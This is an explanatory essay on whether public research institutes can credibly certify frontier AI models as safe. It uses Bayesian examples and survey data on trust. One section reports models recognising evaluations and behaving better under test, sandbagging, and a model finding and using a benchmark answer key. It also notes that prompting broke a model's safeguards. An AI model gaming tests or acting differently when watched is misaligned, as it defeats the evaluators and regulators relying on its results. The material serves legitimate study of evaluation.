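# Can Public Research Bodies Hold the Trust Needed to Certify Frontier AI Safety?

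## What certifying a frontier model means, and whose trust it needs

Governments have been setting up research institutes that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and ten other countries have since founded similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institutes pass their results to governments and developers, and publish some of them. Some lawmakers and researchers would like a body to go further and state formally that a particular model, or the company behind it, meets a safety standard. Aviation regulators already do this for aircraft, and accountants do something similar for company accounts. Most passengers and investors never look at the evidence. People would have to rely on a certificate for an AI model in the same way, so it would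 be worth little unless they trusted the body that issued it.

### From a test to a certificate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the category as models that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. A model leaves the category about a year after newer ones overtake it, so a certifier would face a changing list of models.

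An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Help with cyberattacks was among the first dangers that governments tested for. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK institute worked with the security company Trail of Bits, whose experts divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out, and scored language models on each task against expert performance. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK body then called itself, concluded that the models of the day might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so the finding rested on the experts' judgement. Those models are now obsolete, but evaluations still typically produce an estimate of ability with caveats and no verdict.

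An audit is an outside check of a company's claims, records and safety practices, and it may include evaluations. Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses to help with cyberattacks. An evaluator can test this by sending the model such requests. When the UK institute tried this in 2023 with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately. An auditor would also check whether staff tested the same version that customers now use, whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result, and whether a version with fewer safeguards runs internally, where no outside tester can reach it. For this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the model's internals, and to interview staff.

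Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a model or company meets a stated standard. In the cyberattack case, the certifier would have to specify how much help to a novice is too much, choose which tests count, and rule on whether the model passes. The ruling would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download, even promptly withdrawing the certificate would not recall the copies people already have.

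People also attach consequences to a certificate that they would not attach to a test report. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves alongside the final text, would have let private organisations certify AI models and revoke the certification. If a certified model injured someone and its developer cited the certificate in court, the judge would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A mistaken certificate would therefore have made it harder for victims to win compensation, as well as misleading buyers.

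The hardest part of the decision is judging whether a model is safe because it did nothing dangerous in tests. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety arguments often assume that a model which shows no dangerous capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see warning signs before such a capability arrives. Both premises depend on assumptions about how well anyone can measure and predict what a model can do. A model that fails a set of hacking tasks may complete them a few months later, when someone gives it better tools.

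Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, and only at the top level can the auditor rule out serious deception. They put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible. Any certificate based on a lowest-level audit would rest partly on the developer's own claims.

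### What public bodies do today

Public institutes, such as the UK's, test models and report on them but do not certify them. The UK institute stated in 2024 that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it was not a regulator, and that companies remained responsible for their decisions to release. Its position had hardly changed by October 2026, when the institute said in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not wish to mandate requirements and offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British law, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, of legal powers to obtain models, and of any power to halt a release.

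The US federal government has moved towards classified testing. A 2026 executive order directs national security agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities against a secret benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before its first release to selected partners. The label marks a model as capable enough to worry about, which is close to the opposite of a safety certificate. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled the details.

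American states have gone furthest towards outside checking, and their laws concern audits:

- Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor checks the developer's compliance.
- California passed two laws in September 2026. The final version of Senate Bill 813 dropped the certificates and the courtroom presumption. It tells a state agency to set up, by 2028, a way of designating "independent verification organisations", private auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The bill's sponsor calls the scheme voluntary in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone outside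 it from conducting covered audits, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as assessments of the internal controls needed to comply with state law.
- Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

An auditor under any of these laws could report that a company follows the rules and keeps its own promises, but that report would not certify that its model is safe.

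As of early December 2026, no public testing institute in the countries that lead this work had begun to certify frontier models as safe, though some governments require or plan related checks. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia plans a dedicated AI safety regulator and compulsory independent evaluations, with legislation in early 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires a form of certification, the conformity assessment, for high-risk uses of AI but not for general-purpose models as such. China probably comes closest to state approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of many public-facing services to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, though the main concern is what a chatbot may tell the public.

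### Four kinds of candidate

Government institutes are the obvious candidates to certify frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best known, and its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. They answer to ministers, pay staff from public money and can work closely with security agencies. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Nonprofit evaluators get most of their money from grants and donations. METR, a prominent American research group, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and it supplied some of the demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. Such groups can be quick and expert, but they have no official standing and only as much access to a company as it allows.

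Commercial auditors usually sell their services to the firm they examine. The Transparency Coalition, an American group that campaigns for AI legislation, compares them to the big accounting firms and argues that reputation keeps those firms honest, since Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The case can also support the opposite argument, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. California's independent verification organisations will come from the private sector. Six leading AI companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a pledge that *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes as voluntary.

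No international body with authority over companies tests frontier models, but many have been proposed. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would keep a register of approved operators and inspect the sites where companies train models. Its attraction is that no single government would own the result. The Commons committee is collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety that Britain could pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

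### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a body without checking its work. A body is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance because it is competent, honest and acts in the interest of those relying on it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pressed this distinction in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. She objected to the common wish to "restore trust", as if more were always better, because it is a mistake to trust a dishonest adviser or to refuse to trust an honest one. The sensible aim is to place trust well, which requires evidence that people can assess. O'Neill doubted that transparency alone provides it, since publishing a large number of documents can leave the public no better able to judge.

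If an AI testing institute does excellent work but nobody believes it, its certificates are useless. A trusted institute that does poor work is worse, because people act on what it tells them.

In the standard account, published in 1995 by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, people judge whether a body is trustworthy by its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, so a brilliant physicist may have none in network security. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wishes you well, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that you accept. Recent surveys of trust in scientists, including the 68-country study that Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published in 2025, add openness, meaning willingness to be transparent and to listen to other people's views.

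Any body that checks powerful companies risks politicization and capture. Politicization is the control of a technical body's staff, findings or publications for political ends, or the widespread belief that this is happening. The definition includes the belief because a body can lose its audience over a false rumour of interference as surely as over a true one. Capture is dependence on the firms a body checks, strong enough to distort its findings. Fees are the familiar cause, but an institute that takes no money from industry may still depend on it for access to models, and may hesitate to publish something that would end that access. Neither danger necessarily reduces a body's technical ability. A captured laboratory can keep its best scientists and its equipment, which is one reason outsiders find capture hard to spot.

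### Three audiences

The public, AI companies and other governments would all need to trust a certificate, but they look for different things. Members of the public cannot check a model, so they will mostly rely on the certifier's reputation. Companies have to open their models and records, so they want a tester who understands the technology, keeps secrets and treats competitors alike. Legal powers to compel access reduce the need for their goodwill, but an auditor still learns more from willing staff. Other governments must decide whether to accept the result or repeat the tests, and they will ask whose interests the tester serves.

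UK AISI's experience in the autumn of 2026 shows how far apart these judgements can be. The Commons committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise, and in 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that it had signed an agreement with its American counterpart and begun joint testing. Yet in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". The British institute regained access after 17 days. The US government wanted its own agencies to review the models first, even though the official's explanation did not dispute the institute's competence, which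 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call ability.

The American testing scheme has the reverse problem. Officials in Washington have reason to rely on it because they run it, but the public has little basis for judging it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released the framework in September, a month after settling it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they take no money from the developers.

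Companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI supported both California laws, while BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed Senate Bill 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that the state's chosen verifiers would be competent and credible. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave UK AISI models to test, but Raconteur reports that they objected to British and American institutes using different methods. A company that passed in one country and failed in the other would have good reason to complain.

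Some of these demands conflict. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it withholds proprietary and security-sensitive results. Companies welcome the withholding of those results and would hesitate to cooperate without it. But a member of the public who wants to know why a model passed gets a summary and has to take the rest on trust.

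## How much a certificate is worth when the certifier may be biased

Someone who reads that a model has passed its safety tests can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much the news should change their mind. The formula needs three inputs: how likely the model was to be safe beforehand, how often the test errs, and how likely it is that someone rigged the result. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has good measurements of the real ones.

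### What a pass is worth

Suppose an observer thinks a new model has a 70% chance of being safe, meaning that it would meet the certifier's standard in real use, and that an unbiased test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 300 are not. The test passes 665 safe models and 60 unsafe ones, so a model that passes is safe with probability 665/725, or about 92%. It fails 35 safe models and 240 unsafe ones, so a model that fails is safe with probability 35/275, or about 13%.

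The observer may also suspect that a minister has arranged for the body to pass this model whatever the test shows. If q is the probability of this before any result comes out, a safe model passes with probability (1 − q) × 0.95 + q, and an unsafe one with probability (1 − q) × 0.20 + q. At q = 0.3, these probabilities are 0.965 and 0.44. Weighting them by the 70% and 30% starting odds gives 0.6755 and 0.132, so the chance that a passing model is safe drops to 0.6755/0.8075, or about 84%. The middle column of the table gives the results for other values of q, and the right-hand column covers the opposite suspicion, that the body fails certain models on purpose.

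| Suspicion (q) | Chance the model is safe after a pass, if observers suspect fixed passes | Chance the model is safe after a fail, if observers suspect fixed fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 58% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

At q = 1 the certificate has no value as evidence, and the observer's estimate that the model is safe returns to 70%. The estimate falls only a little when q is small, but whether that matters depends on how much certainty the observer needs. A hospital that will use a model only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe would act on a pass from a certifier it knew to be honest, but not if it put q above about 6%.

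### The ceiling that the test sets

Even with complete trust in the certifier, a pass cannot raise the probability that a model is safe above 92% here, because the honest test still passes a fifth of unsafe models. For one pass to raise it to 99%, the test could pass only about 2% of unsafe models.

Research from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that frontier tests come close to that. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, LASR Labs and UK AISI, 2026), which measures how easily models recognise that they are being tested, reports that they often can. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published cases. In one, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. In another, its model Claude Opus 4.6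 identified the benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, the misbehaviour decreased. *SayDo* (2026), a robot-control benchmark, found a similar pattern in three open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. That comparison shows only a correlation, and suspicion did not always prevent unsafe behaviour. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then poured a chemical anyway.

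If a quarter of the unsafe models that an honest test would have caught recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the share of unsafe models that pass rises from 20% to 40%. A pass then implies only an 85% chance that the model is safe, even if everyone trusts the certifier completely. A 25% suspicion of political fixing lowers the value of a pass on the original test by almost exactly the same amount. An honest certifier removes the risk of fixing but does not stop models from recognising the test.

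More testing of the same kind does not help much either. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use, however many runs it includes. They give a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of test runs, below a 10% limit. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. They propose running the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, measuring the gap, and narrowing the published claim to match. A certificate written this way would state the conditions under which it holds.

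A narrow set of tests raises the error rate too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities needed to deceive its overseers. The reviewers objected that a model with some strategic awareness could underperform on purpose, so its scores set only a lower bound on its abilities. They also found that several of the tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

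The problem weakens fails much less than passes. A model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of doing it, and Vishwarupe and colleagues count such findings among those that remain valid despite the problem. In the example where a quarter of unsafe models escape detection, the chance that a failed model is safe rises only from 13% to 16%.

### Why a fail from a friendly certifier counts in full

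Political bias has a similar asymmetry. Suppose the body leans towards passing a model, perhaps because its own government is promoting the developer, and the model fails anyway. A fixed process would have passed it, so the fail must come from an honest test. If q is the probability that the process is fixed, the chance of a fail is multiplied by (1 − q) for safe and unsafe models alike. That factor cancels, so the probability that the model is safe falls to 13% whether q is 0.1 or 0.9.

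The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers may do best to consult one who shares their leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser alerts a leader to danger in a way that a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

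Suppose a company will use a model unless its chance of being safe drops below 50%. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a certifier passes every model regardless of the evidence, the certifier is still useful to it, because a fail lowers the model's chance of being safe to 13% and the company won't use it. If the company instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the certifier fails every model, the result can't change its decision, because the model's chance of being safe is 58% after a fail and 92% after a pass. The reverse is true for the hospital that requires 90%. A pass from the first certifier gives only 79%, so the hospital still won't use the model, but a pass from the second gives 92%, so it will.

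*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to a policy maker who must also win over a sceptical parliament. She does better with an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's than her own are. Likewise, a government that wants doubters to accept its certificates should choose a certifier they regard as strict.

A certifier that cares about looking independent may also distort its results. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (2018) reports an experiment in which listeners were unsure whether an expert was biased. Even the unbiased experts changed their advice, following what the paper calls a "political correctness" strategy. An honest testing body might similarly fail a home company's model to prove its independence. If observers see even a 10% chance of that, the probability that a failed model is safe rises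 from 13% to 29%, so the fail is weaker evidence that the model is unsafe.

Observers can also revise q, the probability that the body is biased, as results accumulate. In the simplest version, a biased body passes everything, so failing one favoured model shows that the body is unbiased. An honest body would pass about 72.5% of models in this example, so each pass slightly raises q. Five passes in a row would raise it from 30% to 68%. A certifier that has approved every model therefore needs another way to show that it could have refused one, such as publishing the cases in which a developer withdrew or repaired a model before certification.

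### One certificate, two readers

Two people can reason correctly from the same test result and end up disagreeing more than they did before. For example, an American and a Chinese official might both think a Chinese model is 70% likely to be safe before an American government body fails it. If the American thinks there was a 10% chance that the body would fail the model even if it were safe, for political reasons, he now thinks the model is 29% likely to be safe. If the Chinese official puts that chance at 50%, he arrives at 58%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their estimates now differ by 29 points. The US center has published reports on Chinese models, and its readers include both people who think such bias is unlikely and people who strongly suspect it.

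The table also shows that suspicion of bias weakens a fail more than a pass. A 10% suspicion that the result was fixed lowers the probability that a passed model is safe by three points, but raises the probability that a failed model is safe by 16 points, from 13% to 29%. Honest testers fail only 5% of safe models, so with a 10% chance of a fixed fail, most failures of safe models would be fixed ones.

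Beliefs can even move in the opposite direction from the verdict. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, built a rational model in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's good opinion. Something similar could happen with AI if an observer thought that a hostile body targeted a rival's best models and that the best models were also the safest. If the observer initially thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe, and expects the body to fail 90% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, a fail raises that probability to 72%.

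### How people depart from the formula

People may not use Bayes' rule when they judge a certificate. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) reports an experiment with almost the same structure as the calculation above. In it, 201 Americans guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of mostly blue balls after hearing from a "blue" or a "red" expert. Some experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully. The rest always named their own colour, like a body that passes or fails models regardless of the test results.

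When a blue expert said "red", the ball had to be red, because a blue expert would say so only if they knew it was. Yet participants gave blue an average chance of 14% to 31%, depending on the version of the game. The median answer was exactly right in three of the four versions, so a confused minority accounted for much of the average error. Participants also believed biased verdicts too readily. With eight blue balls in ten and a red expert who knew the colour half the time, "red" should have left a 67% chance of blue, but participants put it at 51%. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to trust a body too much when it fails a rival's model and has a motive to do so. Participants earned money for correct guesses but not for accurate statements of confidence, so their stated probabilities are less reliable than their guesses.

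*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports a broader pattern across card experiments, basketball predictions, betting markets and share options, in which people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. In the card experiments, the switch came at a signal that is right about three times in five, and so is 1.5 times as likely to appear when what it indicates is true as when it is false. In the example above, an honest pass is 4.75 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and the ratio for a pass falls below 1.5 only when q exceeds about 0.57. If the pattern carries over, the public would give too little weight to a certificate from a body it trusts and slightly too much to one from a body it mostly distrusts.

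*Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (Liang, 2025) found that people underreact to news from a source whose accuracy is uncertain, especially when the news is good. Share prices showed the same pattern in response to forecasts from analysts with no track record. A pass from a new AI certifier is good news from an untested source, so people would probably react to it less than the formula predicts until the certifier had built up a track record.

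Participants in these laboratory tasks were told the odds, but nobody is told the value of q for a real institution. The results suggest that the calculation mostly predicts the direction of people's reactions correctly but exaggerates how differently they respond to a trusted body and a suspect one.

### What the certifier gains from honesty

Observers will also judge q by what the certifier stands to gain. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can measure quality perfectly and maximizes profit. In many settings, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

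A certifier can earn more by revealing less about the products it certifies. Suppose sellers have products worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, evenly spread, and only the seller knows the value. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier can then give every product the same label and charge just under $50. Buyers learn nothing from the label, so they pay the average value of $50, and every seller still wants it because the price without it is zero. If the certifier published exact values, sellers of low-value products would drop out. Its most profitable fee would be $50, which half the sellers would pay, so it would collect an average of $25 per seller instead of almost $50.

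Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A public institute that charges no fee lacks a monopolist's profit motive for publishing a bare "pass", although it may have other motives. Withholding exact scores also doesn't prove that a certifier is seeking profit. *Coarse Grades* notes that product-safety certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories issue pass/fail labels and keep the measurements confidential. It argues that such labels can leave the public better informed, because sellers of middling products would avoid a scheme that published exact scores.

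The example depends on buyers drawing conclusions from a missing certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain that this is reasonable when the seller decides whether to seek one, because a seller who does not may have something to hide. Buyers cannot draw that conclusion when someone else controls access. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding new models back from UK AISI at the White House's request, so buyers could not infer anything about those models from the lack of a British result.

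Lizzeri's certifier chooses how much to reveal but does not lie. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004, journal version 2005) allows the certifier to take bribes. Suppose an honest certifier earns $1 million a year and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Its future profits are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or $9 million in total. If customers would abandon it for good after one false certificate, it will turn down any bribe smaller than that. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has only $4.5 million to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and tends towards monopoly. Strausz also doubted the American ban, introduced after Enron, on auditors selling consulting to their audit clients. Most people saw the ban as a defence against capture, but it also reduces the future income an auditor would lose by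 lying. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, and experiments on who pays auditors give more direct evidence.

The argument depends on customers discovering the lie, and in Strausz's model they always do, as soon as they use the product. With frontier AI they may not, because a system might give someone crucial help with a weapon years after certification, and investigators might never trace the help to it. If only a third of false certificates were ever discovered, the $9 million deterrent would shrink to $3 million. Strausz's model also fits public bodies poorly because the minister who wants a result rigged may also set the institute's budget, so honesty would put its future income at risk.

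Vaguer certificates may offer some protection against capture. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, show that a certifier is less at risk when it reveals less precise information, because vagueness limits the bribes that sellers will offer. This conflicts with the usual demand for more transparency. If "pass" is the only grade, a strong company has little reason to pay for a better one, but a company that would otherwise fail still has a strong reason to pay for a pass.

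Strausz's case for a single certifier also conflicts with the Bayes calculation. If observers see a 30% chance that a body is biased (q = 0.3), its pass implies an 84% probability that the model is safe. A pass on a second, independent test by the same body raises this only to 87%, since a body that fixed the first result would fix the second. A pass from a different body, equally suspect but with separate motives and tests, raises it to 92%, the same as one pass from a body beyond suspicion. Governments would get that benefit only if the two bodies had different funders and different methods, because an unsafe model that recognises one test may well recognise a similar one.

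## How far people trust scientists, governments and companies

Most people will know nothing about a new AI testing body when it issues its first certificate, so they will judge how likely it is to be biased (the q in the Bayes calculation) by what they think of similar bodies. A public institute is staffed by scientists and run by a government, so trust in both is relevant. Trust in companies matters too, because companies are both the developers under test and the private auditors that some American states want to recognise. Three recent international surveys, which together covered more than 100,000 people, measured trust in one or more of these groups, but none included questions about AI testing.

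### Scientists

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Respondents read a definition of scientists as people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history and psychology, "among other things", then answered twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.62, and no country had low trust on average.

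Scientists scored best on competence, at 4.02, and 78% of respondents thought them qualified to do high-impact research. Integrity averaged 3.58, with 57% thinking most scientists honest, 11% thinking them dishonest, and nearly all the others choosing the middle of the scale. Benevolence averaged 3.55. Openness was lowest, at 3.33, and only 42% believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views. An AI certifier staffed by scientists could therefore expect people to believe that it can find a dangerous ability in a model. Fewer would assume that it reports what it finds, and a certifier that keeps its test methods confidential would struggle to improve on the low score for openness.

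The survey also suggests that institutes that work closely with security agencies could lose public trust. Respondents gave defence and military technology the lowest priority of four possible goals for science, and on average they thought scientists already pursue it too much. People who saw too much emphasis on defence trusted scientists less. The average priority given to defence ranged from 1.88 out of 5 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

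In the United States, liberals trust scientists more than conservatives do. This pattern is weaker elsewhere. Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and political position on the left–right scale in 41 of the 68 countries they studied. They suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology itself. If so, a party could turn its supporters against a scientific body within a few years. Their data are more than three years old. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, 2026) reports on a newer survey of more than 140,000 people, in which the United States is an exception to the decline.

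### Governments

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries, not including the United States. Respondents rated their trust in each institution from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts a 6 or higher as high or moderately high trust. By that measure, 40% trusted their national government, while 43% gave it a 4 or lower.

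| Institution | OECD average | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 66% | 71% |
| Police | 63% | 52% |
| Courts | 54% | 55% |
| National civil service | 45% | 39% |
| International organisations | 45% | 38% |
| National government | 40% | 33% |
| Political parties | 26% | 24% |

People trust the civil service more than the government of the day, but only by five points on average. In South Korea, more people trust the government (51%) than the civil service (41%). An institute that answers to ministers therefore can't count on its civil-service status to protect it from distrust of the government. People trust the courts more, and the courts are the part of the state that most people expect to rule against ministers. International organisations have the same five-point lead over national governments, so an international certifier would start with only a small advantage.

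In the survey question closest to regulatory capture, respondents rated how likely their government was to agree to a corporation's demand for a policy that would benefit its industry but could harm society. According to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 32% expected the government to refuse, up three points since 2023, and 41% did not. The survey had no question about AI companies in particular, but an institute that depends on developers for access to their models would face the same doubt.

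Respondents were somewhat more hopeful about their government's use of evidence. About 42% thought it likely that the government uses the best available evidence in its decisions, and 37% thought it unlikely. People who gave higher answers were 6 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than otherwise similar people, the strongest link the OECD found. This supports having a scientific institute, provided people can see the government act on its results.

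The survey also included a question about regulating new technologies, with AI as the example. Again 42% thought their government would regulate them appropriately "to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly". The share ranged from 60% in Switzerland to 26% in Latvia. Someone who expects light rules that suit business could answer yes as easily as someone who expects strict ones, so the figure measures confidence in regulation more than in safety checks.

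The best recent US evidence is a September 2026 study by the nonprofit USAFacts and AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. In 2026, under Donald Trump, 41% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans did. The average of the two parties' figures fell only from 49% to 45%, but Republicans became the more trusting party. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) found something similar elsewhere, with trust in government most strongly associated with partisanship and people's sense of having a say in politics.

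AP-NORC also asked about the certification of election results, which the American government already carries out. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, 34% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit to give accurate information, 33% moderately, and 32% little or not at all. Election certification has advantages that AI certification would lack, including long practice and a count that both parties can watch.

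### Companies

Edelman, a public relations firm, publishes the best-known annual survey that covers trust in both business and government. For the 2026 edition, it interviewed nearly 34,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025, asking how much they trusted each institution to do what is right (Edelman, 2026). According to Cases.media's *Edelman Trust Barometer 2026*, 76% trusted scientists, 64% trusted business and 53% trusted government. Respondents also rated business above government on ethics and competence. Edelman sells its services to companies, so it is worth checking whether other surveys find the same ranking before relying on it.

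The lead for "business" in general is weak evidence of how much people trust frontier developers. People answering the question may be thinking of their own employer or a local shop, and most of the companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese. Edelman found that respondents trust companies from their own country more than foreign ones. The gap was 31 points in Canada, 29 in Germany and Japan, 25 in the United Kingdom and 16 in the United States. A German would probably be more sceptical than an American of an American company's assurances about its own model, and a check by someone closer to home would be more valuable to the German. The figures cover only companies, so it is unknown whether people also trust foreign testing institutes less.

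### A scientific institute that belongs to the state

In Edelman's survey, scientists lead government by 23 points on trust, so it matters a good deal whether a public AI institute reminds people of scientists or of government. Comparing trust in scientists who work for governments, universities and companies would help to show which, but neither Edelman nor Cologna and colleagues did this. In Britain's long-running Public Attitudes to Science surveys, respondents trusted university scientists more than company scientists to follow the rules of their profession, so the employer evidently can matter. The field can matter too. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* argues that researchers have wrongly treated all scientific occupations as alike, and it measures trust in each of the 45 separately.

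Cologna and colleagues found no credible correlation across countries between trust in scientists and trust in the national government (r = 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In some countries with a reputation for corruption, scientists rank far higher than the government does. The researchers suggest that people there may see scientists as a trustworthy alternative to corrupt elites. If they are right, people trust scientists there because of their distance from the state, and a government institute may not share that trust. The figures for trust in government also came from a different survey with different respondents, so they can't show whether a person who distrusts ministers also distrusts scientists.

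The American figures are the closest thing to a direct test, and they suggest that trust in public research bodies depends more on trust in government than on trust in scientists. Federal agencies employ many scientists and statisticians, most of whom stay when the president changes, yet trust in the agencies' information followed the party in power. The survey question didn't mention scientists, and some of the information people had in mind was surely political. Still, the result suggests that a scientific staff does not by itself keep an agency out of party politics.

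People would probably consider a public AI institute as competent as they consider scientists, but judge its honesty partly by their opinion of the government that owns it. If so, hiring better researchers would do little for the institute's reputation, because competence is already its strongest point. Evidence that it can publish a result its minister dislikes would help more.

### Whether trust in government extends to its use of AI

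A certificate depends on what researchers call trust transfer, in which people who trust an institution extend that trust to whatever it vouches for. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers a related case, the government's own use of AI. The OECD asked respondents how confident they were of six possible results of government agencies using AI, including better services, lower costs, protection of personal data and fair treatment. Of the respondents, 35% were confident of none and 22% were confident of five or six.

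People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust in government are not reliably more hopeful. In Iceland 59% of people trust the national government, compared with 23% in the Slovak Republic, yet in both countries more than 40% were not confident of any of the six outcomes.

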